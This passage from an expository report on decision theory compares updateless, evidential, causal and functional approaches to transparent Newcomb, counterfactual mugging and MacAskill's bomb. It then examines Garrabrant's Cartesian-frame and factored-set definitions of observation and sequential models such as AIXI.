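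On an intermediate view, the agent also updates on seeing the full box, but may not hold that observation fixed when it supposes a different act. According to Arbital, timeless decision theory without its updateless feature works this way. The agent accepts that the box is full, but infers that it would have been empty if the agent's algorithm had returned "both", and so takes one box. The updateful version of FDT in MacDermott and colleagues' classification keeps the contents fixed whether it supposes taking one box or both, and so takes both. "Updating on an observation" is therefore ambiguous, since learning that something is true doesn't by itself imply that it would have been true whatever the agent did.

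### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, also from 2009, distinguishes updateless choice from this intermediate view. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the $100.

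If Omega is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. If Omega instead predicts either policy correctly with probability *r*, paying is still better when *r* exceeds 50.5%.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse. They have seen that the coin landed tails, so paying can't cause them to get the $10,000 and isn't evidence that they will. Agents that follow the intermediate view also refuse, because the coin would have landed tails whatever their algorithm chose.

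Planning ahead and looking first are not equivalent here either, but for a different reason than in the transparent Newcomb problem. The payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, so the terms of the sum are no longer independent. The policy doesn't affect what the agent observes, because the coin is fair.

Paying is harder to defend than one-boxing in front of a full box. Most people who take only one box when both are full leave with a million dollars. Someone who pays Omega leaves with $100 less, knowing that they would have received the compensating $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. The defence of paying is that the agent would have gladly agreed to the deal just before the toss, while the opposing view is that learning the result makes the deal worthless to the agent.

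The case also raises the question of which earlier standpoint the agent should use. If Omega tosses a fair coin, everyone agrees on what the agent should have believed before the toss. But Omega could instead use the parity of some distant digit of π, which was always fixed and which an agent with a fast enough computer could have known from the start. An updateless agent would then have to pretend not to know some mathematics, and the idea of updateless choice doesn't determine how much.

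### Should the agent act on what it sees?

Yudkowsky and Soares support one-boxing with a comparison to *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert, and it considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent that follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying. If it foresees this, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind.

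They regard the hitchhiker's choice as equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem. Being in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. They suggest that the framing explains why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes, and mention that refusing to pay also means betraying somebody who saved your life. This last point weakens the comparison, because the hitchhiker's promise and debt are reasons to pay that have nothing to do with prediction, and the agent in front of the boxes has made no promise.

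Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment doesn't rely on morality. Given enough notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box on seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. Some causal decision theorists reject this inference. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, and Simon Burgess accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself now to an act that will be irrational later. A real commitment also changes the later situation, for instance by attaching a penalty to taking the $1,000. An agent that has made no such commitment can still take the $1,000 freely when it sees the full box.

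Another of their arguments, about the value of information, counts against EDT in particular. An evidential agent would pay not to look into the second box, just as it would pay Schwarz's demon to stay silent. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, puts the most it would pay at $799,000 if the predictor is 90% reliable. An updateless agent never has this incentive if the predictor responds only to how the agent would choose, because the agent can always pick a policy that prescribes the same act for every observation. A causal agent doesn't pay either, since it takes both boxes whether it looks or not.

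The remaining argument for FDT is that its followers end up richer. They almost always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one. Gibbard and Harper answered an earlier version of this argument, which concerned the standard problem, by saying that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis prefers to say that such a predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the reward comes before the choice.

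Lewis asked whether one-boxers have to accept that a predictor could reliably reward irrational choices in advance, and reluctantly concluded that they don't. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If the agent believes the announcement, the supposedly irrational choice becomes excellent evidence of a million. EDT then counts that choice as rational, so the story contradicts itself. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reliably reward what EDT calls irrational in this way, unless the reward came as a surprise.

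Lewis's proof assumes that the choice is still evidence about the million while the agent deliberates. That assumption fails in the transparent problem, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, and the predictor can reward one-boxing in advance without contradiction or surprise. Evidentialists then face the same taunt they direct at causal decision theorists, as Greene also notes.

They can still answer it without giving up their case for one box in the standard problem. A character called Erica does so in *Riches and Rationality*. She knew that her box was empty, while her friend Fred knew that his contained the million. She argues that they faced different choices because they had different evidence, so his greater wealth doesn't show that she chose badly. If we compare only agents with the same evidence, one-boxers leave richer in the standard problem, where everyone has the same evidence,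 and two-boxers leave richer in the transparent problem.

Wells defends CDT with a stricter standard, under which comparing agents' wealth is informative only if they had equal opportunities. In his "Bluecomb" case, an observer fills the box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who always leaves the $1,000 behind gets rich, but only because of their eye colour and despite their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the cases differ because Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's predicted act. Wells answers with a predictor that scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Spohn disagreed with other causal decision theorists over the same question of whether such a property is more like an eye colour or a decision.

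Wells then constructs a case in which everyone has equal opportunities and EDT does badly. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do. It turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and it forecast "free", turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and it forecast "buy", and otherwise tosses a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

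The light depends on both the contents and the forecast. Once the agent knows whether the light is on, its own act becomes evidence about the contents, although it wasn't before. With a perfect predictor, EDT assigns these values:

| What the agent sees | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

The evidential agent would therefore buy the box whatever it saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. It foresees this, so it pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

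This is a good argument against EDT, but not against ignoring what one sees. The contents don't depend on the agent's policy, so an updateless agent also takes the box for free and averages $1,000. EDT goes wrong because it conditions on both the light and its own act.

Greene thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether an imaginary experiment should vary people's acts or vary their decision theories before the prediction. He favours varying their decision theories, because he wants a close connection between rationality and success. But someone who already sees a full box can no longer take part in that experiment. They can only choose an act, and they will not regret taking both boxes.

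### When the observer may be a simulation

All of this assumes that an agent that sees a full box knows the box is full. A predictor who applies the conditional rule has to find out how the agent would react to a full box, and the most direct method is to simulate the agent looking at one. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated agent also seems to see a million dollars, but the predictor hasn't filled the real box yet.

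An agent that sees a full box may therefore be the simulation. Neal's argument about the standard problem relied on the same possibility, but here it also affects what the agent has observed. The agent has observed only that a box *looks* full, which is true both in the simulation and in front of the real boxes.

To calculate what follows, suppose that the predictor runs one perfect simulation and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one. Assume also that the simulated agent and the real participant both want the *participant* to have as much money as possible, and that the participant would take one box if it is full and both if it isn't. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation. Then the participant receives:

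| | The agent is the simulation | The agent is the participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking one box is better than taking both by $999,000 × *p* − $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* exceeds 0.001. If *p* is 0.5, taking one box is better by $499,000. This is an ordinary causal calculation, as in Neal's argument.

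The probability *p* that an agent seeing a full box is the simulation depends on what it expects to choose. If it is sure it will take one box, the simulation and the participant both see a full box, so *p* is 1/2. If it is sure it will take both, the participant sees an empty box, so only the simulation sees a full one and *p* is 1. One-boxing is better for every *p* from 1/2 to 1.

The assumption about money matters more. A simulated agent that cares only about money it can spend itself gains nothing by enriching the participant. An agent that is selfish in this way and equally likely to be the simulation or the participant does better by taking both boxes, because it gets another $1,000 if the boxes are real.

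The argument also applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega simulates its request for $100 only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be the simulation after heads or the real agent after tails. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same value that an updateless agent assigns to the policy of paying. The agent reaches this value by updating on everything it has observed, including that it can't tell which copy it is.

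Like Neal's argument, this reasoning fails if the predictor's method creates no observer. CDT and EDT would then again recommend taking both boxes. An updateless agent takes one box in either case, because it considers only how the prediction depends on its policy.

### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill published a well-known objection to FDT in 2019. In his "Bomb" case, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it chooses that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, then put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right and left it out if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor,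 so it has no reputation or future bargains to protect.

MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have too, there would be no bomb, and the agent would save $100. He finds this recommendation absurd, because the agent can see the bomb. The recommendation also violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would yield should choose the act with the best result.

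Defenders of FDT reply that MacAskill looks at the policy only in the case where it goes wrong. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when it sees a bomb there will almost never see one. It dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise keeps its $100. An agent that would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always sees it and pays the $100. Judged before the prediction is made, taking Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. People accept far greater risks to save far less, for example when they drive across town to a cheaper shop.

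The two sides disagree about what the agent has observed. MacAskill thinks the agent has learned that Left contains a bomb, and must hold that fact fixed when it considers each choice. The defender of FDT treats the sight of the bomb and the note as an input to the agent's function, and asks what the function should return for that input wherever anyone runs it. FDT evaluates the response as though the agent did not yet know what MacAskill says it knows, that it is in the one unlucky case.

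The defence also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's rule for filling the boxes doesn't specify. If the predictor showed the simulation an empty Left box with no note, the agent's response to seeing a bomb would have no effect on whether there is one, and FDT would recommend Right. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb and read the note.

In that case, the agent might be the simulation, and seeing a bomb doesn't show that there is one. The arithmetic is much less favourable to FDT than with a full box. Let *p* again be the probability that the agent is the simulation, and assume that the agent cares about the real person and considers death as bad as losing $10 million. Taking Left saves the real person $100 if the agent is the simulation and kills the real person if it isn't, so Left is better only if *p* exceeds 99.999%. An agent that expects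 to take Right has a *p* of only 1/2, because the simulation and the real person would both see the bomb, so it should take Right. An agent that is already almost certain it would take Left can conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation, so it should take Left. The simulation argument supports whichever choice the agent already expected to make, so it can't persuade an undecided agent to take Left.

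Another reply is that nobody should believe the story. Suppose the agent initially thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor was a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. If the agent is disposed to take Left and then sees a bomb, a fraud is about 10¹⁵ times as likely as an honest error, and taking Left against a fraud just kills the agent. An updateless agent still takes Left, because before it looked, a one-in-a-billion chance of death cost it about one cent by the same valuation, compared with the $100 it expected to save. It would take Right only if its initial probability of fraud was above one in 100,000. Most people would have at least that much doubt about a stranger's claim to be nearly infallible, so an updateless person who met this predictor in real life would probably pay the $100. MacAskill's description rules out that doubt, so an updateless agent that accepts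 the description has to take the box with the bomb.

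## Can observation be defined without first separating agent from environment?

MacAskill and the defenders of FDT agree that the agent in his story sees a bomb, but they disagree about what it observes in seeing it. The working definition of an observation doesn't settle this, because the agent sees the bomb before it acts and can make its act depend on what it sees. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has proposed two stricter definitions that don't assume an agent with fixed inputs and outputs. Both start from a set of possible worlds and define observation in terms of the difference the agent's options make within that set.

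### A matrix of choices and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* is a matrix whose rows are ways the agent can be, columns are ways the environment can be, and cells are the possible worlds that result. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) writes it as a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of rows, *E* is the set of columns, and *a* · *e* is the world in row *a* and column *e*.

A Cartesian frame looks like a decision table, but it needs no probabilities or payoffs, and a row can be a policy or a disposition as well as an act. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents it as a generalisation of such a table. The line between agent and environment is part of the frame, not of the world. A corporation, for example, is a single agent at one level of description, while at another its sales department is an agent and the finance department is part of that agent's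 environment. A frame therefore does separate agent from environment, but the same set of possible worlds can have many frames that draw the line in different places.

An *event* is a set of worlds, as it was for Savage. The agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside it. An event is *controllable* if the agent can do both.

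An event *S* is *observable* if, for any two rows *x* and *y*, the agent also has a row that follows the policy "if *S*, do as *x* does; otherwise, do as *y* does". This row must produce the same world as *x* in every column where the world it produces is in *S*, and the same world as *y* in every other column.

Garrabrant's example is an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
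| Umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

An agent that must choose before seeing the weather has only the top two rows. It controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can't observe rain, because no row combines an umbrella in the rain with no umbrella in the sun. An agent that sees the weather first has all four rows, so rain is observable. It also gains some control, since it can decide whether its umbrella matches the weather.

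The definition keeps the second half of the working definition, that the agent can make its act depend on the information, but drops the requirement that the agent have the information before it acts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* discusses some odd results of this. A bystander with only one option, and so a single row, counts as observing everything, because every conditional policy is trivially available to it. An agent that decides everything counts as observing nothing. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, the agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, because its options make no difference in that column. It also loses all control, because every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent can't prevent an event that includes that world or ensure one that excludes it.

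### Why no event is both

An agent can't observe what it controls, provided that the frame has at least one column. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that *S* is observable, and that some column contains a world inside *S*, from row *x*, and a world outside *S*, from row *y*.
2. The agent must then have a row *z* that follows the policy "if *S*, do as *y* does; otherwise, do as *x* does".
3. If *z* produces a world inside *S* in this column, it must be the same world that *y* produces, which is outside *S*. If *z* produces a world outside *S*, it must be the same world that *x* produces, which is inside *S*. Both are contradictions.
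4. So if *S* is observable, every column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it.
5. If *S* is also controllable, one row lies entirely inside *S* and another lies entirely outside it. Every column then contains a world of each kind, which contradicts step 4.

For instance, an agent that could observe whether it carries an umbrella would need a way to carry one exactly when it doesn't. The exception for frames without columns is a technicality, because each row of such a frame lies trivially both inside and outside every event.

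The theorem bears on the debate about whether deliberating agents can predict their own acts. If, in a frame, an agent can both ensure and prevent an act, then it can't treat that act as given. This is much weaker than the thesis Spohn and Levi defended. Frames contain no probabilities, so an agent can be 70% confident that it will take one box without contradicting the theorem.

Garrabrant gave a second proof in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020). He showed that an agent that can observe *S* amounts to two agents, one that chooses for the columns inside *S* and one for the columns outside it. If the original agent could ensure *S*, the second agent would have no columns to choose for. If it could also prevent *S*, the first agent would have none either, so the frame would have no columns.

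A reader, Ramana Kumar, found an error elsewhere in the same post. Garrabrant had claimed that if an agent can choose which of two agents to be, it controls only what one of the two already controls. Kumar's counterexample has one agent that can ensure an event but not prevent it, and another that can prevent it but not ensure it. An agent that can choose which of them to be controls the event, although neither of them does. Garrabrant withdrew the claim, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

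### The transparent boxes as a frame

What follows applies these definitions to the transparent Newcomb problem. The application is original here, not Garrabrant's. Every cell of a frame must contain exactly one world, so the predictor has to use the conditional rule, which fills the box if the agent would take one box on seeing the million. Under the plain rule, there would be nothing to write in the rebel's row. The rows are the four policies:

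| Policy | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one box | Full, takes one | Empty, takes one |
| Always both | Empty, takes both | Full, takes both |
| One box only if full | Full, takes one | Empty, takes both |
| One box only if empty | Empty, takes one | Full, takes both |

With a perfect predictor, the frame has only the "right" column. The agent can ensure that the box is full by always taking one box, and prevent it by always taking both. "The box is full" is therefore controllable, so it isn't observable.

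The agent sees accurately, and two of the policies respond to what it sees. But observing the full box would require a row that matches "always both" if the box is full and "always one box" if it is empty. The rebel seems to follow this policy, but it never sees a full box and ends up with one empty box, whereas "always one box" produces a full one.

If the predictor can make mistakes, the frame has both columns, one for correct predictions and one for errors. No row is full in both columns or empty in both, so the agent no longer controls, in the strict sense, whether the box is full. Each column still contains both full and empty boxes, so the agent still can't observe whether the box is full. Both results hold even if the chance of error is one in a trillion.

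The result changes if the columns are the contents of the box:

| Policy | Full | Empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one box | Full, takes one | Empty, takes one |
| Always both | Full, takes both | Empty, takes both |
| One box only if full | Full, takes one | Empty, takes both |
| One box only if empty | Full, takes both | Empty, takes one |

This frame has the same structure as the umbrella case in which the agent sees the rain, so "the box is full" is observable and not controllable. Garrabrant and colleagues also use the box's contents as columns when they describe the standard Newcomb problem. In that version the agent has only two rows, like the agent that can't see the rain, and it neither observes nor controls the contents.

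Whether the agent observes the full box depends on which frame we choose. A causal decision theorist will prefer the frame whose columns are the box's contents, because the agent's choice has no influence on them. A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) will prefer the frame whose columns are the predictor's accuracy, because the prediction follows the agent's policy. The frames also differ in which worlds are possible. The first includes a world where the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, which the second excludes if the predictor is perfect.

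### Observation in factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines observation without a separate set of environments. The definition uses *partitions*, which sort the possible worlds by their answer to a question, such as whether it is raining. A *factored set* is a set of worlds with a list of basic questions, called factors, such that each combination of answers describes exactly one world, so the answer to one factor never restricts the answers to the others.

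Two partitions are *orthogonal* if no factor is needed to settle both. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution on the factored set. Likewise, they are orthogonal given some further fact exactly when they are conditionally independent given that fact in every such distribution.

Let *A* be the partition of worlds by what the agent chooses, and *W* the partition by everything the agent cares about. With ⊥ for "is orthogonal to", the agent observes an event *E* if:

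- *A* ⊥ {*E*, not *E*}, so its choice can't affect whether *E* holds, and
- *A* ⊥ *W* given not *E*, so if *E* fails, its choice can't affect anything it cares about.

Garrabrant's explanation is that the agent can safely *assume* that *E* holds, even though *E* may be false. If *E* is false, the agent's choice makes no difference, so the agent loses nothing by having assumed otherwise.

For the umbrella, the factors could be the weather, what the agent does if it sees rain, and what it does if it sees sun. The agent cares about the weather and whether it has an umbrella. Its response to rain doesn't affect the weather, and on a sunny day it doesn't affect the umbrella either. The part of the agent that chooses this response therefore observes rain, and the part that chooses the response to sun likewise observes sun. Garrabrant says that an agent observes the answer to a question if the agent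 can be divided this way, with one part for each possible answer. An agent that makes a single choice for all weather can't be divided this way, because its choice matters whether or not it rains.

He then applies the definition to two cases from the previous section. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't observe the contents of the box, because how it would respond to a full box affects whether the box is full. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice doesn't affect the coin. But if the coin lands heads, the agent's willingness to pay after tails determines whether it receives $10,000, so it doesn't observe that the coin landed tails.

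These are the same two dependencies that made planning in advance differ from looking first. When neither is present, an updateless agent and one that conditions on what it sees choose the same acts. Under Garrabrant's definition, only these cases count as observation.

This makes the definition useful, but it can't settle the dispute about the bomb. The agent's response to seeing a bomb affects whether there is one, so by this definition the agent hasn't observed the bomb. MacAskill can accept the terminology and still point out that the agent will burn to death if it takes the box.

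The definition can also be applied to just one part of the agent in the transparent problem, an analysis that is again original to this report. Under the conditional rule, what the agent would do on seeing an empty box does not affect the contents, nor does it affect what the agent takes if the box is full. The part of the agent that chooses this response therefore does observe the empty box, and it can safely take both boxes.

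A less welcome feature is that what an agent observes depends on what it cares about. An agent that doesn't care what happens if the coin lands heads does observe tails, so it can refuse to pay Omega. But someone who refuses may well say that they are such an agent, because the coin didn't land heads and the $10,000 no longer matters to them. Cartesian frames have a similar feature. If the worlds in the umbrella example recorded only the weather, the top two rows would be identical, and an agent that can't see the rain would count as observing it.

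Garrabrant describes this part of his paper as "much more speculative" than the rest and thinks some of its ideas will very likely lead nowhere.

### Supposing that one fact were different

Factored sets also provide a test for whether it is clear what would have happened if some fact had been different. If we change one factor, the others stay as they are, so the result is always well defined. This isn't true of every partition. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour as the factors. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. If a blue 0 had been green, it would have been a green 0, but if it had been grue, it could have been either a green 0 or a blue 1.

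Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if its answer also settles every factor it depends on. Colour passes this test, but the distinction between bleen and grue doesn't. Because the test is so strict, he adds a weaker one, which a partition passes if it screens off the factors behind it from everything the agent cares about, so that it doesn't matter which of those factors we change.

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem usually fails even the weaker test, because supposing that the agent takes one box doesn't specify why it does. The predictor probably foresaw the choice if the agent was following its rule, but probably didn't if the agent made a last-second slip.

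Garrabrant has proposed viewing evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) as two ways of supplying the missing detail. EDT weights the possible backgrounds by their probability given the act, so one-boxing mostly comes with a one-boxing rule and a full box. CDT supposes the agent would have performed the act whatever the background, so the box's contents do not depend on the act. If an act is counterfactable, no detail is missing and the two theories agree.

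He thinks that when the two answers differ, both are wrong, and the right one depends on how the agent reaches its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma with a psychologically similar opponent, for example, the players share some of their reasoning but not all of it. This seems to describe most real cases better than either extreme, but the agent then has the hard task of working out which parts of its reasoning are shared.

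### Does a calculation count as an observation?

Suppose the second box is opaque again, but the predictor is a short program, and the agent has the predictor's code and a much faster computer. The agent can then work out the prediction before choosing. Decision theorists call this case "agent simulates predictor".

The result of the calculation is an observation under the working definition, since the agent has it before acting and can respond to it. The agent has the same four policies as in the transparent problem. The only difference is that the agent calculates the prediction instead of seeing whether the box is full.

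If an agent that follows EDT calculates the prediction and conditions on the result, it takes both boxes whatever the result is. The predictor may be able to prove this from the agent's code without repeating the agent's long calculation. If so, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower EDT agent that couldn't work out the prediction would have taken one box and received $1,000,000, so the faster computer costs the agent $999,000.

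Neither of Garrabrant's definitions distinguishes between calculating and looking. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that an agent's observables include everything that follows logically from what it observes, not only its immediate sensory data. Both definitions instead distinguish results that depend on how the agent would respond to them from results that don't. An agent that multiplies two long numbers unrelated to its choices can rely on the answer as it would on a thermometer, but it can't rely in the same way on a calculated prediction of its own response.

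Garrabrant discusses a variant in which the agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose. How the agent would respond to such a proof helps determine whether it receives one. He therefore wants to say that the choice of response comes before the proof in "logical time", a generalised order of dependence that can differ from clock order. The proof must also compress the agent's deliberation, because otherwise the agent couldn't take it in. He suggests that the case makes sense only if the full proof is not a "true input" to the agent.

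This fits the requirement that an agent's choice must not affect what it observes. But the agent has still read the proof, and the suggestion leaves open which of the proof's details the agent may use. Garrabrant hopes frames can help by allowing something to be an input to a greater or lesser degree, but he has not worked this out.

It is also unclear what the possible worlds are in such a case. If we hold the agent's code fixed, the prediction is a fixed mathematical fact. If we also admit only consistent worlds, the agent can be only one way, so the frame has a single row. The agent then observes everything, including its own act, and controls nothing. If we instead let the code vary from row to row, the prediction varies with it, and the agent can't observe the prediction. Neither frame contains an agent that learns the prediction and then has a choice to make.

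Garrabrant considers it a major open problem to extend frames to agents that are uncertain about mathematics. He thinks factored sets are closer to handling logical dependence but "still far from ready". Two fair coins illustrate one obstacle. Whether the coins match is independent of how either one landed, but the two results together determine whether they match. In a factored set, a partition that is orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the pair, so orthogonality can't represent this pattern. He expects the pattern to occur often in probabilities for mathematical statements.

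### Who chooses the frame?

Both definitions assume that the agent has several options. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the framework's "most fundamental building block" is the assumption that an agent can freely choose among its acts. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter presents frames as an alternative to assuming a sharp line between agent and environment. Shah adds that because frames take choice as basic, they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. They describe agency from the inside, for someone who has already decided to treat part of the world as making choices. The definitions can't determine which alternatives to its actual act a deterministic agent should consider.

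The mathematics also doesn't determine which part is the agent. Exchanging the rows and columns of a frame gives another frame, with the agent and environment swapped. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere is the agent, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets are the environment. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant sees this flexibility as an advantage because he wants to compare different ways of drawing the agent boundary. In Newcomb's problem, however, people disagree about which boundary is right, and they can all construct a valid frame.

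Observability also depends heavily on which options a frame includes. Consider someone who may carry an umbrella always, never or only in the rain, but who can't bring themselves to carry one only in the sun. Without that fourth option, rain isn't observable, even though this person can respond to it sensibly. Adding options can also make something unobservable. If an agent that sees the weather acquires a machine that can make it rain, the "sun" column now contains a rainy world, and rain stops being observable even if the agent never uses the machine.

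A single frame also has no order of events. In chess, White can't make the first move depend on Black's reply, so the reply isn't observable in White's frame for the whole game. Garrabrant deals with this by transferring the moves White has already made from the agent to the environment. Once the first move is part of the environment, Black's reply becomes observable to the agent that makes the remaining moves. As the game goes on, this agent controls less and observes more, so the boundary between agent and environment shifts with every turn.

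Garrabrant suggests a more modest use for orthogonality, as a simplifying assumption that an agent makes when deciding. An agent that sees that a coin landed heads might assume that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. The assumption may be only approximately true, but an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to work with approximations.

The agent may have no way to check such an assumption. A full box looks the same whether a predictor or a coin toss determined its contents, but by Garrabrant's definition the agent observes the contents only in the second case. Suppose the agent assigns probability *q* to a perfect predictor having applied the conditional rule, and believes that otherwise a fair coin decided whether to put in the million. Taking only that box when it is full gains $999,000 over always taking both boxes if there is a predictor,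 and loses $500 on average if there isn't. Judged in advance, it is the better policy if *q* exceeds about 0.05%.

An updateless agent can make this comparison without deciding whether it has observed anything. An agent that conditions on its observations needs the definition of observation, but it can't apply it without first knowing whether anyone predicted its response.

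## What counts as an observation for an agent that learns from experience?

The standard model in *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from rewards, specifies in advance what counts as an observation. At each step, the agent performs an act and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its *history* is the sequence of acts and percepts so far, and its policy assigns the next act to each history. Whatever arrives through the percept channel counts as an observation, whether or not it depends on how the agent would respond to it.

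AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent of this kind. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could produce. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, AIXI gives that environment an initial weight of 2^(−K). It then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well, and chooses the act with the highest expected future reward. Each environment takes the agent's act as an input, so AIXI learns which environment it is in from what follows an act, but not from the act itself.

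*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this kind of model *dualistic*. Such a model assumes that the agent influences the environment only through its acts, and that the environment has no other information about the agent. This is accurate for a chess program but false in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor knows something about the agent before the agent acts.

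AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains, no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI agent.

### When does an act become evidence?

Everitt, Leike and Hutter put the agent inside its environment by adding a hidden state that influences both its percepts and its acts. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full, which stands in for whatever the predictor detected. Write *h* for the history, *a* for the next act, *e* for the percept that follows and *u*(*e*) for its utility. The value of the act is

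V(*h*, *a*) = Σ P(*e* given …) × [*u*(*e*) + V(*h*, *a*, *e*)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts and V(*h*, *a*, *e*) is the value of following the policy from then on. The agent has a fixed lifetime, so the calculation ends. There are two evidential ways to fill the gap and one causal way:

| Form | Probability of the next percept | Evidence about the hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- |
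| Action-evidential | P(*e* given *h*, *a*) | The history and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | P(*e* given *h*, *a* and the rest of the policy) | The history, the next act and all planned responses |
| Causal | P(*e* given *h*, do(*a*)) | The history only |

In all three forms, the agent's past acts are evidence because they are part of the history. The forms differ in how they treat acts the agent has not yet performed.

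In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is 50% likely to be full. According to the agent's model of itself, it takes one box with a probability of 99% if the box is full and 1% if it is empty, whether or not it has looked. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
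| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

In the first row, looking is no evidence about the contents, so the action-evidential agent expects to find an empty box half the time. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan to take one box as evidence, so it expects to see a full box 99% of the time. But once it has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it would abandon the plan. The definition excludes such a plan because it allows only policies that the agent would still follow at every later step. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look and take one box, while the causal agent takes both and doesn't care whether it looks. The policy-evidential agent evaluates whole policies,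 but it is not updateless, because it conditions on each percept as it arrives.

Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents choose differently in a problem about a parasite. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite, and a carrier loses 10 units of utility unless it has paid a doctor 4 units for treatment. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and carriers are more likely to pet kittens. Neither agent would pet one. The policy-evidential agent treats this restraint as evidence of good health even before a kitten appears. It expects to lose only about 3.5 units without treatment, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent treats its restraint as evidence only when it meets a kitten. It expects to lose about 4.3 units without treatment, so it pays the doctor.

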